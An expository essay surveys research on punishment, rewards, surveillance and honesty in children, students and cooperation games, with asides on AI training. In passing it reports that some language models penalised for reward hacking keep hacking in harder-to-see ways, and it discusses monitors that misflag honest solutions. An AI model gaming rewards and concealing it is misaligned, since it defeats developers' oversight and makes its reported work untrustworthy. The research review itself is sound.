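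In 1975, Lepper and Greene gave 80 preschool children puzzles to solve. They told some that an adult would watch them by camera most of the time, told others that an adult would watch now and then, and told the rest nothing about being watched. Some of the children also expected a reward. When the puzzles appeared in the classroom a few weeks later, the children who had worked under surveillance played with them less than those who hadn't. The children who had expected a reward also played with them less than those who had not expected one.

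Edward Deci and Wayne Cascio had already tested threats in a 1972 conference paper. Students worked on puzzles, and some of them knew that a buzzer would sound if they failed to solve one in time. Afterwards, left alone with the puzzles and no buzzer, those students spent less time on them than students who had worked without the threat.

In the forbidden-toy studies, a strong threat did not reduce the child's desire to do something the adult wanted to stop, whereas a threat or a camera in the puzzle experiments weakened existing interest in an activity the adult wanted to encourage. A penalty for cheating at schoolwork could in principle have both effects, leaving a pupil just as keen to cheat and less interested in the work. None of these studies tested both effects at once.

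### The argument over a hundred experiments

By the 1990s, researchers had run enough experiments on rewards to argue at length about how to combine the results. The usual measure of an effect's size is *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Suppose unrewarded people spend an average of 10 minutes of their free time on a puzzle, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A *d* of −0.40 means rewarded people spend 2 minutes less on average.

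Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and found that, overall, rewards made almost no difference to how long people kept at an activity in their free time. Praise increased it. Tangible rewards such as money and prizes reduced it by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the harm came from rewards that people expected and received just for doing the task. Cameron and Pierce thought this harm was easy to avoid in practice and saw little reason for teachers to give up rewards.

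Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan answered in 1999 with 128 experiments. They found that tangible rewards which people expected reduced later free-time activity whatever the terms:

| Kind of reward | Effect on later free-time activity (*d*) |
|---|---|
| For taking part in the task | −0.40 |
| For completing the task | −0.36 |
| For performing well | −0.28 |
| Unexpected | about 0 |
| Praise | +0.33 |

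Much of the disagreement was over which tasks and rewards to average together. Deci and his colleagues argued that a reward can only undermine an interest that exists, so their main analysis left out tasks that people had found dull from the start. Cameron and Pierce had included them. Deci's side also objected to averaging praise with prizes, because a positive effect and a negative one then cancel out. Cameron's side replied that many tasks at school and work are dull, so an average that left them out would mislead a teacher.

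In 2001 Cameron and Pierce, with Katherine Banko, published a new analysis that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on dull tasks. Tangible rewards that people expected still reduced the time they later chose to spend on interesting tasks when the rewards were only loosely tied to performance. By then the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested, but they still differed over rewards for good performance, which Deci's group found harmful on average and Cameron's group found harmless or helpful.

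An experiment with 188 women students at Southern Methodist University shows why that question is hard. Some students earned more for playing a word game better than others, and some earned more for playing more of it. The first group generally went on playing for longer afterwards. But the experimenters also told half of each group that they had done badly and the other half that they had done well, regardless of how they had actually done. In the second group, the students who were told they had done badly played on for longer than those who were told they had done well. Payment for performance gives people information about their ability as well as a reason to act, and the two can have opposite effects.

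None of these analyses included penalties. The claim that a threat or a camera weakens interest rests on a handful of small studies, such as those of 1972 and 1975, and seems plausible because of the much larger literature on prizes. Without direct evidence, the most one can assume for penalties is probably the effect found for prizes, which is between a quarter and two-fifths of a standard deviation on tasks people like.

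### Dissonance or self-perception

The psychologist Daryl Bem offered a simpler explanation of the same findings, called self-perception theory. He thought that people often learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances. An outsider who sees a boy ignore a robot after a mild warning will guess that he doesn't care for robots. If the boy has just heard a severe threat, the outsider can't tell whether he likes them. In Bem's account, the boy who got the mild warning makes the same guess about himself, and he doesn't have to feel any discomfort to do so. OpenTextBC's *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* presents the Harvard toy experiment as a case of children using their own behaviour to judge what they like.

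Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict that a mild threat lowers liking, so the toy experiments can't decide between them. The pen result is harder for dissonance theory to explain. A child who likes drawing and gets a prize for it has no clashing beliefs, and so no discomfort to reduce, but she still loses interest. Self-perception theory easily explains this.

Other experiments do show signs of discomfort. In 1974 Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a harmless pill before asking them to write an essay against their own views. Students led to expect that the pill would make them tense hardly changed their opinions, apparently because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Students led to expect that it would relax them changed more than usual. A common compromise is that dissonance operates when people act against a firm view, and self-perception when their views are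 weak or the act doesn't conflict with them. Both theories require people to notice what they have done and draw a conclusion from it, and a trained model may not do anything comparable.

Dissonance theory also changed as the evidence came in. By 1978 critics were saying that its later versions, which relied more on a need to protect one's self-esteem than on a need for consistency, amounted to a different theory. The most important change was about choice. Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen and Cooper argued early on that people change their attitudes only if they felt free to refuse, according to *Cognitive Dissonance*, a page by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research.

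Darwyn Linder, Cooper and Edward Jones tested this in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, published in 1967. An earlier study by Milton Rosenberg had found that larger payments produced more attitude change, the opposite of Festinger and Carlsmith's result. Linder and his colleagues suspected that Rosenberg's procedure had committed people before they knew what they would earn. They got his result when they copied the procedure closely, but when they altered it so that people could realistically decline, the smaller payment produced more change. On this evidence, a small incentive changes minds only if people know about it before they commit and can still say no.

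### The 2024 replication

Giving people a choice became the standard way to produce dissonance in the laboratory. An experimenter asks students to write an essay against their own opinion, telling some that they can refuse and others that they must write it. If the theory is right, the students who had a choice should shift further towards the essay's view.

In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a test of this in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Some were asked to write an essay against their own views and reminded that the choice was theirs, some were told to write one without that reminder, and others wrote a neutral essay. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the first two groups, but people who had written against their own views ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written a neutral essay.

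So writing the essay had an effect, but feeling free to refuse had no detectable further effect among nearly five thousand people. The writers may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which requires neither discomfort nor inference from one's own behaviour. It is also possible that a line about free choice on a modern consent form no longer gives students much sense of having chosen. That explanation would save the theory but make it very hard to test.

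The replication didn't directly test the forbidden-toy effect, because it varied choice, not the size of a threat, and its participants wrote essays instead of resisting temptation. But the forbidden-toy experiments come from the same period and the same theory, their samples were far too small by current standards, and no project on a comparable scale seems to have repeated them. Freedman's difference between seven in ten and three in ten is large enough to deserve some weight, but I expect a careful repeat of his experiment would find a smaller one.

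### When a mild threat isn't enough

The results above come only from children who obeyed. Freedman invited back only the boys who had left the robot alone, which introduced little bias because nearly all the boys in the study had done so. If the mild threat had stopped only half of them, it might have looked effective only because the boys who obeyed were those who cared least about robots and would have ignored this one six weeks later anyway.

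Angela Biaggio and Aroldo Rodrigues ran a forbidden-toy experiment with schoolchildren in Rio de Janeiro in 1971, and varied how likely the child was to be found out. The percentages are of children who left the toy alone:

| Chance of detection | Severe threat | Mild threat |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 90% |
| Low | 80% | 45% |

When detection was likely, the mild threat worked as well as the severe one. When it was unlikely, more than half of the children under the mild threat played with the toy, so an adult who chose that threat in the hope of a lasting effect would not have got immediate obedience from most of them. The experiment also didn't clearly support the prediction about liking, and the children came from lower-middle-class families, so the Harvard result may not apply to children everywhere.

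Disobedience may also have lasting effects. In 1958 Judson Mills gave sixth-grade pupils a contest with prizes and a chance to cheat, and asked for their views on cheating before and after. Pupils who had resisted became harsher about cheating, and those who had cheated became more lenient. A threat slightly too weak to stop a child from cheating could therefore leave that child more tolerant of cheating than before, because a child who gives in has a reason to decide that cheating isn't so bad.

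The threat therefore has to be strong enough to stop the act but too weak to explain why the person stopped. Aronson and Carlsmith managed this because every child in their study obeyed when a man they knew and liked said he would be annoyed. The children probably cared a lot about his good opinion, and in Kelman's terms they may have been protecting a relationship. He also never had to carry out a threat in the sessions they reported, so the experiment compares two warnings that worked. It does not show how mild or severe punishment affects children who have broken a rule.

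## Harsh punishment and lying in children

In *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (2011), Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee, psychologists at McGill University and the University of Toronto, compared 84 three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in the same West African neighbourhood. Teachers at one school hit children with a stick, slapped them or pinched them for misbehaving, while teachers at the other used time-outs and reprimands. Talwar and Lee used this existing difference because it would be unethical to assign children to beatings. They had in mind Rousseau's claim that children are naturally good and that harsh treatment by adults makes them dishonest.

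Each child played a guessing game about a hidden toy. Partway through, the adult told the child not to look at the toy and briefly left the room, while a hidden camera recorded the child. When the adult returned, they asked whether the child had peeked. Most of the children at both schools had. Of those who peeked, 94% at the punitive school and 54% at the other denied it, according to Carol Church, who writes for a University of Florida family blog.

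The adult then asked what the toy might be. This question is harder for a child who has denied peeking, because the child also has to pretend not to know. Small children often give themselves away at this point. Philip Trum, in McGill's staff newspaper, describes a child who guesses that the toy is a red dog and explains, "I saw it". Children from the punitive school were better at keeping up the pretence, for example by deliberately naming the wrong toy. The University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011) describes their lies as more convincing.

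So the beatings had not taught most of these children to leave a forbidden thing alone when no adult was in the room. If the school caused the difference between the two groups, its pupils brought to the new game a readiness to deny things and some skill at doing so.

### What two schools can't settle

Talwar and Lee tested 84 children but compared only two schools, which would have differed in more than how they punished. One may have had stricter parents, larger classes or older pupils who passed on tips about getting away with things, and any of these differences could have produced the gap. Parents had chosen the school, whereas in the Haifa study the researchers chose at random which centres got the fine.

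The children's dishonesty probably didn't cause the beatings, since a school is unlikely to pick three-year-olds for their lying. Differences in wealth may not explain much either. Talwar, Lee and Stephanie Carlson's companion study, *Effects of a punitive environment on children's executive functioning*, covered 63 slightly older children at two West African private schools, where the parents were largely civil servants, professionals and merchants, as McGill University reported. It also accounted for the children's verbal ability and their parents' beliefs about discipline, but it didn't measure lying.

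The second study measured executive functioning, the skills people use to hold back an impulse or keep a plan in mind, and its results suggested that the punitive school might cause long-term harm. This is surprising given the first study, because keeping up a lie takes those same skills. If both studies used the same schools, the better liars probably didn't have better self-control, and practice seems a likelier explanation for their skill. Outsiders can't easily check whether the schools were the same, because the researchers keep the locations confidential.

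Talwar and Lee also tested each child only once. A child who lies at a school where adults carry sticks may be truthful at home, so the study doesn't show whether the children had become more dishonest in general or had learned what to expect from adults who ask that sort of question.

Talwar later led an experiment that avoids the problem of comparing schools, because the researchers decided what each child heard. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work* describes how they told 372 children aged four to eight not to peek at a toy on a table behind them, then left each child alone with it for a minute. Before asking the children whether they had peeked, the researchers led some to expect punishment for peeking. They also told some that telling the truth would make the adult happy, and others that it would make them happy with themselves. Of the 251 children who peeked,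 167 lied about it.

According to *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior*, children who heard that the truth would please the adult were more truthful than those who heard no appeal. An appeal to the child's own standards worked better when the child didn't expect punishment. In this experiment, the threat of a punishment much milder than a beating was enough to weaken a reason for honesty. But the experiment measured only one answer a few minutes later, so it doesn't show the effect of years of such threats.

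Children also lie without attending a harsh school. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reports that 68 of 80 primary-school children who had peeked in a similar test lied about it. The difference Talwar and Lee found may therefore be partly one of timing, with the punished children lying at four as readily as others do at eight.

### Hoffman on force and explanation

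A beating shows a child that an adult objects to something, but not why. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that explaining why was the most important part of discipline. He distinguished three ways parents respond to misbehaviour. If a boy pushes his sister off a swing, a mother using power assertion smacks him or takes away his bicycle. A mother using love withdrawal stops speaking to him, and one using induction points out that his sister is crying because he hurt her.

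In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein published a study of how these methods related to seventh-graders' moral development. They asked children and parents about discipline at home. To measure guilt, they had the children finish stories about someone who had done wrong. They also asked mothers whether the child owned up to misdeeds, teachers whether the child took responsibility for them, and classmates which children were considerate. Among middle-class children, those whose mothers often explained and seldom used force did better on most of these measures. Love withdrawal made little difference, fathers' methods had few clear links with the measures, and the pattern hardly appeared among working-class children.

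Hoffman later offered an account of how a parent's explanation works. A child who feels no pressure won't listen, but one who feels too much becomes frightened or angry and doesn't take in the explanation. A child who does take it in feels sorry for the person hurt, and then guilty. Over the years the child remembers the idea but forgets who supplied it, so it comes to feel like the child's own. The forbidden-toy experimenters believed something similar about mild and severe threats, except that the children at Harvard had to find a reason for themselves, whereas Hoffman's parent supplies one.

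The weakness of this evidence is that parents adapt their discipline to the child. A parent might explain things to a daughter who listens and smack a son who doesn't. Hoffman and Saltzstein also relied on mothers to report whether children owned up, and mothers can't know about misdeeds they never discovered. Nobody in that study observed what children did when alone.

### Kochanska on willing and grudging obedience

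Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, observed children when they were left alone. She noticed that toddlers obey in two different ways. A child who shows committed compliance eagerly takes up the mother's request, while one who shows situational compliance cooperates without much conviction and tends to stop when the mother stops prompting. Both children put the toys in the basket, so a parent who checks only whether the toys are there can't tell the two kinds of compliance apart.

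*Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect, the Quality of Child Compliance to Requests* (1995) covered 103 mothers and their children, aged 26 to 41 months. The researchers coded how each child obeyed, observed the child alone with tempting objects that were off limits, and asked the mother to rate how well the child had adopted her rules. Kochanska and Aksan followed up at preschool age in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* and found that only committed compliance was associated with keeping the rules. Committed compliance in toddlers also predicted rule-keeping at preschool age, but situational compliance didn't.

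Kochanska and Coy, in *The development of self-regulation in the first four years of life*, followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months. In "don't" sessions mothers forbade something attractive, and in "do" sessions they asked for something tedious, such as clearing up toys. Committed compliance, meaning willing obedience, predicted what children did when alone, both at the time and later, even after controlling for how forcefully the mother used her power. But these links held within each kind of rule. A child who willingly left attractive toys alone in front of his mother was likely to leave them alone by himself, though this was a poor guide to whether he would tidy up by himself. There was only modest evidence that willing obedience extended to other adults. Children may therefore apply even the rules they have internalized quite narrowly.

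Kochanska's work can't show that gentle parenting makes children obey willingly. Fearful children and those with good self-control obeyed willingly more often, mostly when told not to do something, so temperament may explain part of the link between the two. She proposed that children who obey willingly come to see themselves as good, and that this view of themselves then guides their conduct. In her *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, data from 74 children supported this for boys but not for girls.

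Grudging obedience may also develop into self-control. *From compliance to self‐regulation*, which used data on 1,364 American children, describes situational compliance as a first stage that leads to committed compliance and then to self-control. If that is right, a two-year-old who tidies up only while his mother watches may be at an earlier stage, and a single measurement would misjudge him.

### The dispute over spanking

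Most research on harsh discipline concerns physical punishment and its effects on behaviour in general, and researchers disagree about how much it harms children. *Spanking and child outcomes* (Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor, 2016) pooled 111 effect sizes representing 160,927 children. It examined 17 outcomes, such as aggression and mental health problems, and found a significant average link between spanking and worse results for 13 of them. The findings were similar across study designs. Elizabeth Gershoff said in the University of Texas at Austin's *Risks of Harm from Spanking Confirmed by Analysis of Five Decades of Research* that spanking was not associated with more compliance, immediately or in the long run.

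Critics have doubted both how large the harm is and whether punishment causes it. *Physical punishment of children by US parents* summarises two earlier meta-analyses with milder conclusions. Robert Larzelere and Brett Kuhn concluded in 2005 that a smack with an open hand could be effective for children aged two to six when other discipline had failed. Christopher Ferguson concluded in 2013 that the long-term harm was real but "trivial to small", and warned that exaggerating it would make researchers lose credibility.

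Spanking may be linked to antisocial behavior because difficult children get more of every kind of discipline. Studies try to account for this by measuring how a child behaved at the start and asking whether spanking predicts any change from there. Larzelere, Ronald Cox and Gail Smith reviewed 14 such studies in *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking?*, published in 2010. Seven combined ordinary spanking with harsher treatment, such as hitting a child with an object. In the other seven, the statistically significant standardized effects were between 0.05 and 0.07. At that size, a child whose parents spank one standard deviation more than average would end up at most 0.07 standard deviations more antisocial, too small a difference to notice in a single child.

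They then reanalysed one of the strongest studies, with data on 785 American children, and ran the same calculation for other things parents do about bad behaviour. Grounding and psychotherapy also appeared to make children more antisocial. The original measure of early behaviour was probably too crude to capture how troubled some of the children already were, and with a fuller measure all of these effects stopped being significant. This doesn't show that spanking is harmless, but it does show that a small effect of this kind could come from how the children already behaved. Similar results across study designs don't rule this out if most of the designs share the same flaw.

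Recent work from Singapore suggests that harsh punishment and children's dishonesty may each increase the other. The National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) describes a study that followed 302 families with children aged seven to nine. Harsh punishment at seven predicted more lying and cheating at eight, which in turn predicted harsher punishment at nine. Milder discipline and ignoring the child did not predict dishonesty. In a second study, of 479 families, 61% of children cheated at a dart game at about age six, and children whose fathers had enforced rules strictly and with little explanation were more likely to cheat. Both studies are correlational. The researchers think strictness affects dishonesty by shaping what children believe about themselves, such as that they must never make mistakes.

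Studies of harsh punishment could also understate its harm. Many of the studies that Larzelere and his colleagues reviewed relied on mothers to report how the child behaved. If harsh punishment makes children better at hiding things, their mothers will see less of what they do and report less misbehavior.

### When a lie pays

A small sum in Becker's style shows why harsh punishment might encourage lying in particular. A child has already peeked, and an adult asks about it. Owning up costs the punishment, *F*. Lying costs something in effort and guilt, *c*, and the child still gets the punishment if the adult sees through the lie, which has probability *q*. Lying is the cheaper choice when

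*c* < (1 − *q*) · *F*.

Suppose *c* is 2 and adults see through half of all lies. If the punishment is a time-out worth 3, lying saves the child 1.5 on average, which is less than *c*, so the child doesn't lie. If it is a beating worth 10, lying saves 5, and the child lies. The beating also makes skill at lying more valuable. A child who lies well enough to be caught only one time in five saves another 3 points under the beating, but less than 1 under the time-out. With these invented numbers, the harsh school produces more lies and more skillful ones, as Talwar and Lee found.

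This calculation explains the lying much better than the peeking, which should have been rarer at the harsh school but apparently wasn't by much. Four-year-olds probably give in to curiosity before they think that far ahead. The children may also not have calculated anything. *Pathways to honesty*, a 2025 article on habitual lying, suggests that lying can become a reflex because it repeatedly wards off hostility. For that to happen, children only need to repeat the lies that work, much as some language models that developers penalise for hacking keep doing it in ways that are harder to see.

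Explaining a rule can change both *c* and the temptation itself. A child who understands that peeking spoils the game has some reason not to peek, and one who cares about the adult's trust is more reluctant to lie. A beating provides neither that understanding nor that concern for trust, and it leaves the toy as interesting as before. The best reading of these studies is therefore that harsh punishment teaches children to conceal a forbidden act when the act stays attractive and nobody has given them a reason to avoid it. The evidence that harshness teaches concealment when the act stays attractive is one comparison of two schools, one experiment with mild threats and some correlations within families. The evidence that the lack of a reason matters is thinner still, because none of these studies tested whether harshly punished children would own up if they were also given good explanations.

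## Cooperation games with and without punishment

Economists who run cooperation games set what a selfish act earns and what a penalty costs, and they can remove the penalty between rounds. Researchers who study harsh schools don't have this control, so the games are better suited to testing what happens when a penalty is removed. Researchers have since had language models play some of these games. The drawback is that the human players are mostly students who divide small sums with strangers for an hour or two.

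### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. The project pays every member the same amount, whatever they put in. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four. Player *i* earned

*π*<sub>i</sub> = *y* − *g*<sub>i</sub> + *a* · (*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + *g*<sub>3</sub> + *g*<sub>4</sub>)

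in each round, where *y* is the 20 tokens each player starts with, *g*<sub>i</sub> is the player's own contribution, and *a* is what each player gets back for every token in the project, which was 0.4. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 of it, but the group as a whole gains 0.6, because all four players receive 0.4.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each contribute 20 tokens and Dan contributes nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. Anna, Ben and Carla finish with 24 tokens each, and Dan finishes with 44. Everyone would have had 32 if Dan had contributed too, and 20 if nobody had. Contributing nothing, which economists call free riding, earns Dan the most whatever the others do.

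Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage, in which players saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. If Anna, Ben and Carla each give Dan one point, he loses 30% of his 44 tokens and keeps 30.8, slightly less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. But each of them pays a token for this and gets nothing back that round. Players who care only about money would never punish, and if everyone knows that, Dan can expect to keep all 44 tokens. Standard theory therefore predicts that nobody contributes, with or without the second stage.

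At the University of Zurich, 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group throughout, while a computer reshuffled the others every round. Their average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were nothing like the prediction:

| Groups | Rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | All ten | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled | Last | 1.9 | 12.3 |
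| Fixed | All ten | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed | Last | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players paid to punish one another, and they assigned more punishment points to people whose contributions fell further below the others' average. In the fixed groups, players who received points for contributing less than the full 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

A longer working paper with the same title (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) gives more detail on how punishment affected earnings. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. Fehr and Gächter also asked 33 other people to imagine that they had contributed 16 tokens, that two group members had contributed 14 and 18, and that the fourth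 had contributed 2. Their median anger at the fourth member was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who imagined being the free rider expected even more anger, with a median of 7. A low contributor who lost tokens in Zurich probably understood that the others disapproved, but disapproval is much less obvious from a line on a monthly day-care bill.

### When the punishment stage ended

Some of the Zurich players could punish each other in the first ten rounds. They then learned that they would play a new ten-round experiment without punishment, and their contributions fell immediately. In the reshuffled groups, the average contribution had been about 12 tokens. It dropped significantly in the eleventh round and settled slightly below 2 by the eighteenth.

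Punishment doesn't seem to have done lasting damage either. Other players had the ten rounds without punishment first, so we can compare them with players who had already faced it. In the fixed groups, players contributed about 7.4 tokens without punishment if they had faced it earlier and 7.6 if they hadn't. In the reshuffled groups the averages were 3.4 and 4.5, but they come from only three sessions, which differed from each other by nearly as much. After the penalty was removed, people mostly behaved as they would have if they had never faced it, unlike the Haifa parents, who were still later than they had been at the start.

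Adding punishment changed behavior as quickly as removing it. When players who had started without punishment learned that the next ten rounds would include it, they contributed more in their next decision, before anyone had assigned a punishment point. According to the working paper, people who only repeat what has earned them money before wouldn't raise their contributions so suddenly. The players understood the new rules and guessed how others would react.

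Some of the players who stopped contributing in Zurich may have had a norm of cooperation that applied only while others kept to it, rather than simply calculating their own gain. Contributions almost always decline in public goods games without punishment, even in groups that have never had it. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to people who are willing to cooperate if others do, but who want to give a little less than the others. If a group starts at 10 tokens and each member then gives nine tenths of the previous round's average, contributions fall below 4 tokens by the tenth round, even though nobody in the group is a complete free rider.

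### Punishing people who cooperate

Most of the punishment in Zurich fell on people who had contributed too little. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the target three. In some cities, however, players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had as harshly as they punished free riders, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment.

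Average contributions in seven of the cities show how much the effect of punishment varied:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment did not significantly change contributions in five of the 16 cities. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90).

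Revenge seems to be part of the explanation. Players who were punished in one round tended to spend more on punishing cooperators in the next, presumably because they suspected cooperators of punishing them. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. But these are correlations across 16 groups of students, and the countries differ in many other ways.

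Punishing cooperators weakens the incentive to cooperate. A player who contributes all 20 tokens gets 8 back, for a net loss of 12. If free riders lose an average of 15 tokens to punishment and full contributors lose 1, contributing saves 14 tokens, which more than covers that loss. If full contributors lose 6, contributing saves only 9, so free riding earns more even though the punishment for it hasn't changed. Becker's formula leaves this out because it assumes that only offenders risk a penalty. Consistent with this calculation, low contributors responded less to each punishment point they received in cities with more antisocial punishment. A monitor that often flags honest solutions as hacks would weaken a training-time penalty in the same way.

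### A fine held in reserve

*Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) studied a trust game in which one player could threaten another for personal gain. The 238 students, recruited in a lunch room at the University of Bonn, played once in anonymous pairs. Each pair had an investor and a trustee, who both started with 10 money units. The investor could send any part of the 10 units to the trustee, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. The investor also stated how much they wanted back, but the trustee could return any amount, including nothing. If the investor sent all 10 units, the trustee had 40. If the trustee then returned 20, both finished with 20, but if the trustee returned nothing, the investor finished with nothing.

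For 24 of the pairs, there was no penalty. In another 45, the investor could announce a fine of 4 units if the trustee returned less than the requested amount, or choose not to. The trustee saw this choice before deciding. A purely selfish trustee would return up to 4 units to avoid the fine and nothing if there wasn't one, so the threat should have increased the amount returned. The averages were:

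| | No fine available | Fine available but waived | Fine threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 24 | 15 | 30 |
| Units the investor sent | 6.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Units the trustee returned | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of the tripled sum returned | 41% | 48% | 30% |
| Investor's final earnings | 11.3 | 13.8 | 9.2 |

On average, investors who threatened a fine ended with less than the 10 units they started with. A third of the trustees they threatened returned nothing, while every trustee whose investor waived the fine returned something.

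Investors chose whether to threaten a fine, and those who chose not to had also sent more money, so trustees may have returned more to reward their generosity. Fehr and Rockenbach adjusted for the amounts the investor sent and requested, and found that trustees still returned about 4.6 units less when threatened. This adjustment is more convincing than usual because trustees knew nothing else about the investor that could have influenced them.

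But the only randomised comparison was between pairs with the fine available and pairs without it. Trustees returned an average of about 8.2 units across all 45 pairs with the fine available, compared with 7.8 without it, so having the option made little difference overall. Trustees were more generous when the investor could have threatened a fine but didn't than when no fine was available, so part of the gap between the last two columns comes from trustees rewarding investors for not making the threat.

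The size of the request also mattered. Returning two thirds of the tripled sum gives both players equal earnings. When investors asked for more than this and threatened a fine, trustees returned 22% of the tripled sum, compared with 60% when investors asked for as much without a threat. When investors asked for two thirds or less, the threat reduced returns only from 43% to 35%, which wasn't statistically significant. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that people resist sanctions they consider unfair. Players in Zurich paid to punish free riders, and the others could see the punishment as fair, whereas investors in Bonn who threatened a fine to get the larger share were using it for private gain.

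Fehr and Rockenbach then ran the game with another 50 pairs and showed the investors how trustees had responded the first time. Even so, 34 of the 50 investors chose the threat. The researchers thought these investors wanted to punish cheats even at their own expense.

### Ethical decisions and business decisions

The trustees in Bonn seem to have judged the person who made the threat, but a sanction might also change what kind of decision people think they are making, even if they have no opinion about who imposed it. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) tested this in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*. Participants played managers in a polluting industry and decided how far to keep to an agreement to cut emissions. In two studies, they cooperated less under a weak system of inspections and fines than with no system at all. In the second of these, those who faced sanctions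 were more likely to see the choice as a business decision and less likely to see it as an ethical one.

Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that people who see an ethical decision do what they think is right, and the size of the fine matters little to them. People who see a business decision compare the expected fine with the gain, as Becker's offender does. Imagine 100 managers, of whom 60 see an ethical question and comply when there is no fine, while the other 40 pollute. A small fine that inspectors rarely impose might leave only 20 who see an ethical question. The other 80 pollute because the expected fine is less than the gain. If the fine is large enough, all 80 comply because complying is cheaper. A weak sanction can therefore be worse than none, but a strong one can be better for as long as it lasts.

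The economist Samuel Bowles explained the effect of the day-care fine in much the same way, though he allowed for other readings. Tenbrunsel and Messick's game shows that participants can adopt the business frame without any earlier relationship to damage, so this explanation depends less on the details of what happened in Haifa.

*It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2022) later showed that the frame itself affects how much people misrepresent facts. People in the two frames differ in how far they weigh costs against benefits and how much they care about others, and changing these ways of thinking made people more or less honest. This suggests that a sanction needn't produce a business frame if it keeps the harm to others in view.

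An accounting experiment by Matthew Sooy supports this. Sanctions that held managers personally at fault made them more aware of the ethical side of a decision and more compliant. Sanctions aimed at the firm did too, whether or not they assigned fault. A penalty for being at fault implies that somebody did wrong, whereas people can treat a small flat charge as a cost of doing business.

### Incentives that weaken motives and incentives that strengthen them

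Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty such experiments in 2012. Crowding out was common, but in some cases incentives strengthened people's concern for others, which economists call crowding in. They proposed four ways an incentive might change people's motives. It can reveal something about the person who introduced it, as the threat did in Bonn and perhaps the notice did in Haifa. It can suggest what kind of situation people are in, as in Tenbrunsel and Messick's studies. It can make people feel controlled, which some resent. Over a longer period, living with incentives can affect which values people acquire.

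These mechanisms don't always work against the incentive. If people learn that whoever set a fine wants to protect the group, or that others disapprove of the act, the fine can add to their own reasons for complying. Bowles contrasts the Haifa fine with Ireland's tax on plastic shopping bags, which the government introduced in 2002 after a publicity campaign. The tax was 15 cents a bag, and use fell by around 90%. The campaign had told shoppers why the bags were a problem, whereas the Haifa notice didn't explain to parents why lateness was a problem. But the two cases also differ in the act, the country and the alternatives, since it's easier to bring a bag from home than to leave work early.

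The survey's conclusion that crowding out is common depends partly on which experiments people choose to run. Economists already expected incentives to work, so an experiment in which they backfire is more interesting to write up. Crowding out also doesn't appear everywhere people have looked for it. In 2023 Florian Schneider and colleagues reported in *Nature* that paying people to get vaccinated had not caused the unintended harms that critics had feared. That study tested a reward, so it is weak evidence about fines, but it is evidence that small payments don't automatically damage people's motives.

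### What remains after the sanction

The Zurich players' cooperation returned to roughly what it would have been without punishment. In 2006 Laetitia Mulder and colleagues found a worse result in three experiments. After they removed a sanction for failing to cooperate, participants who had faced it trusted the others less and cooperated less than participants who had never faced one.

The researchers explain this by what people can learn from each other's behaviour. If your neighbours contribute when nobody faces a fine, you have reason to think they want to. When there is a fine, you can't tell whether they contribute only because of it. Once the fine is removed, you expect them to stop, so you stop too. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* extends the argument to workplaces, where employees' beliefs about their colleagues' motives affect whether they cooperate. Cooperation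 falls because people trust each other less, even if they care about cooperating as much as before.

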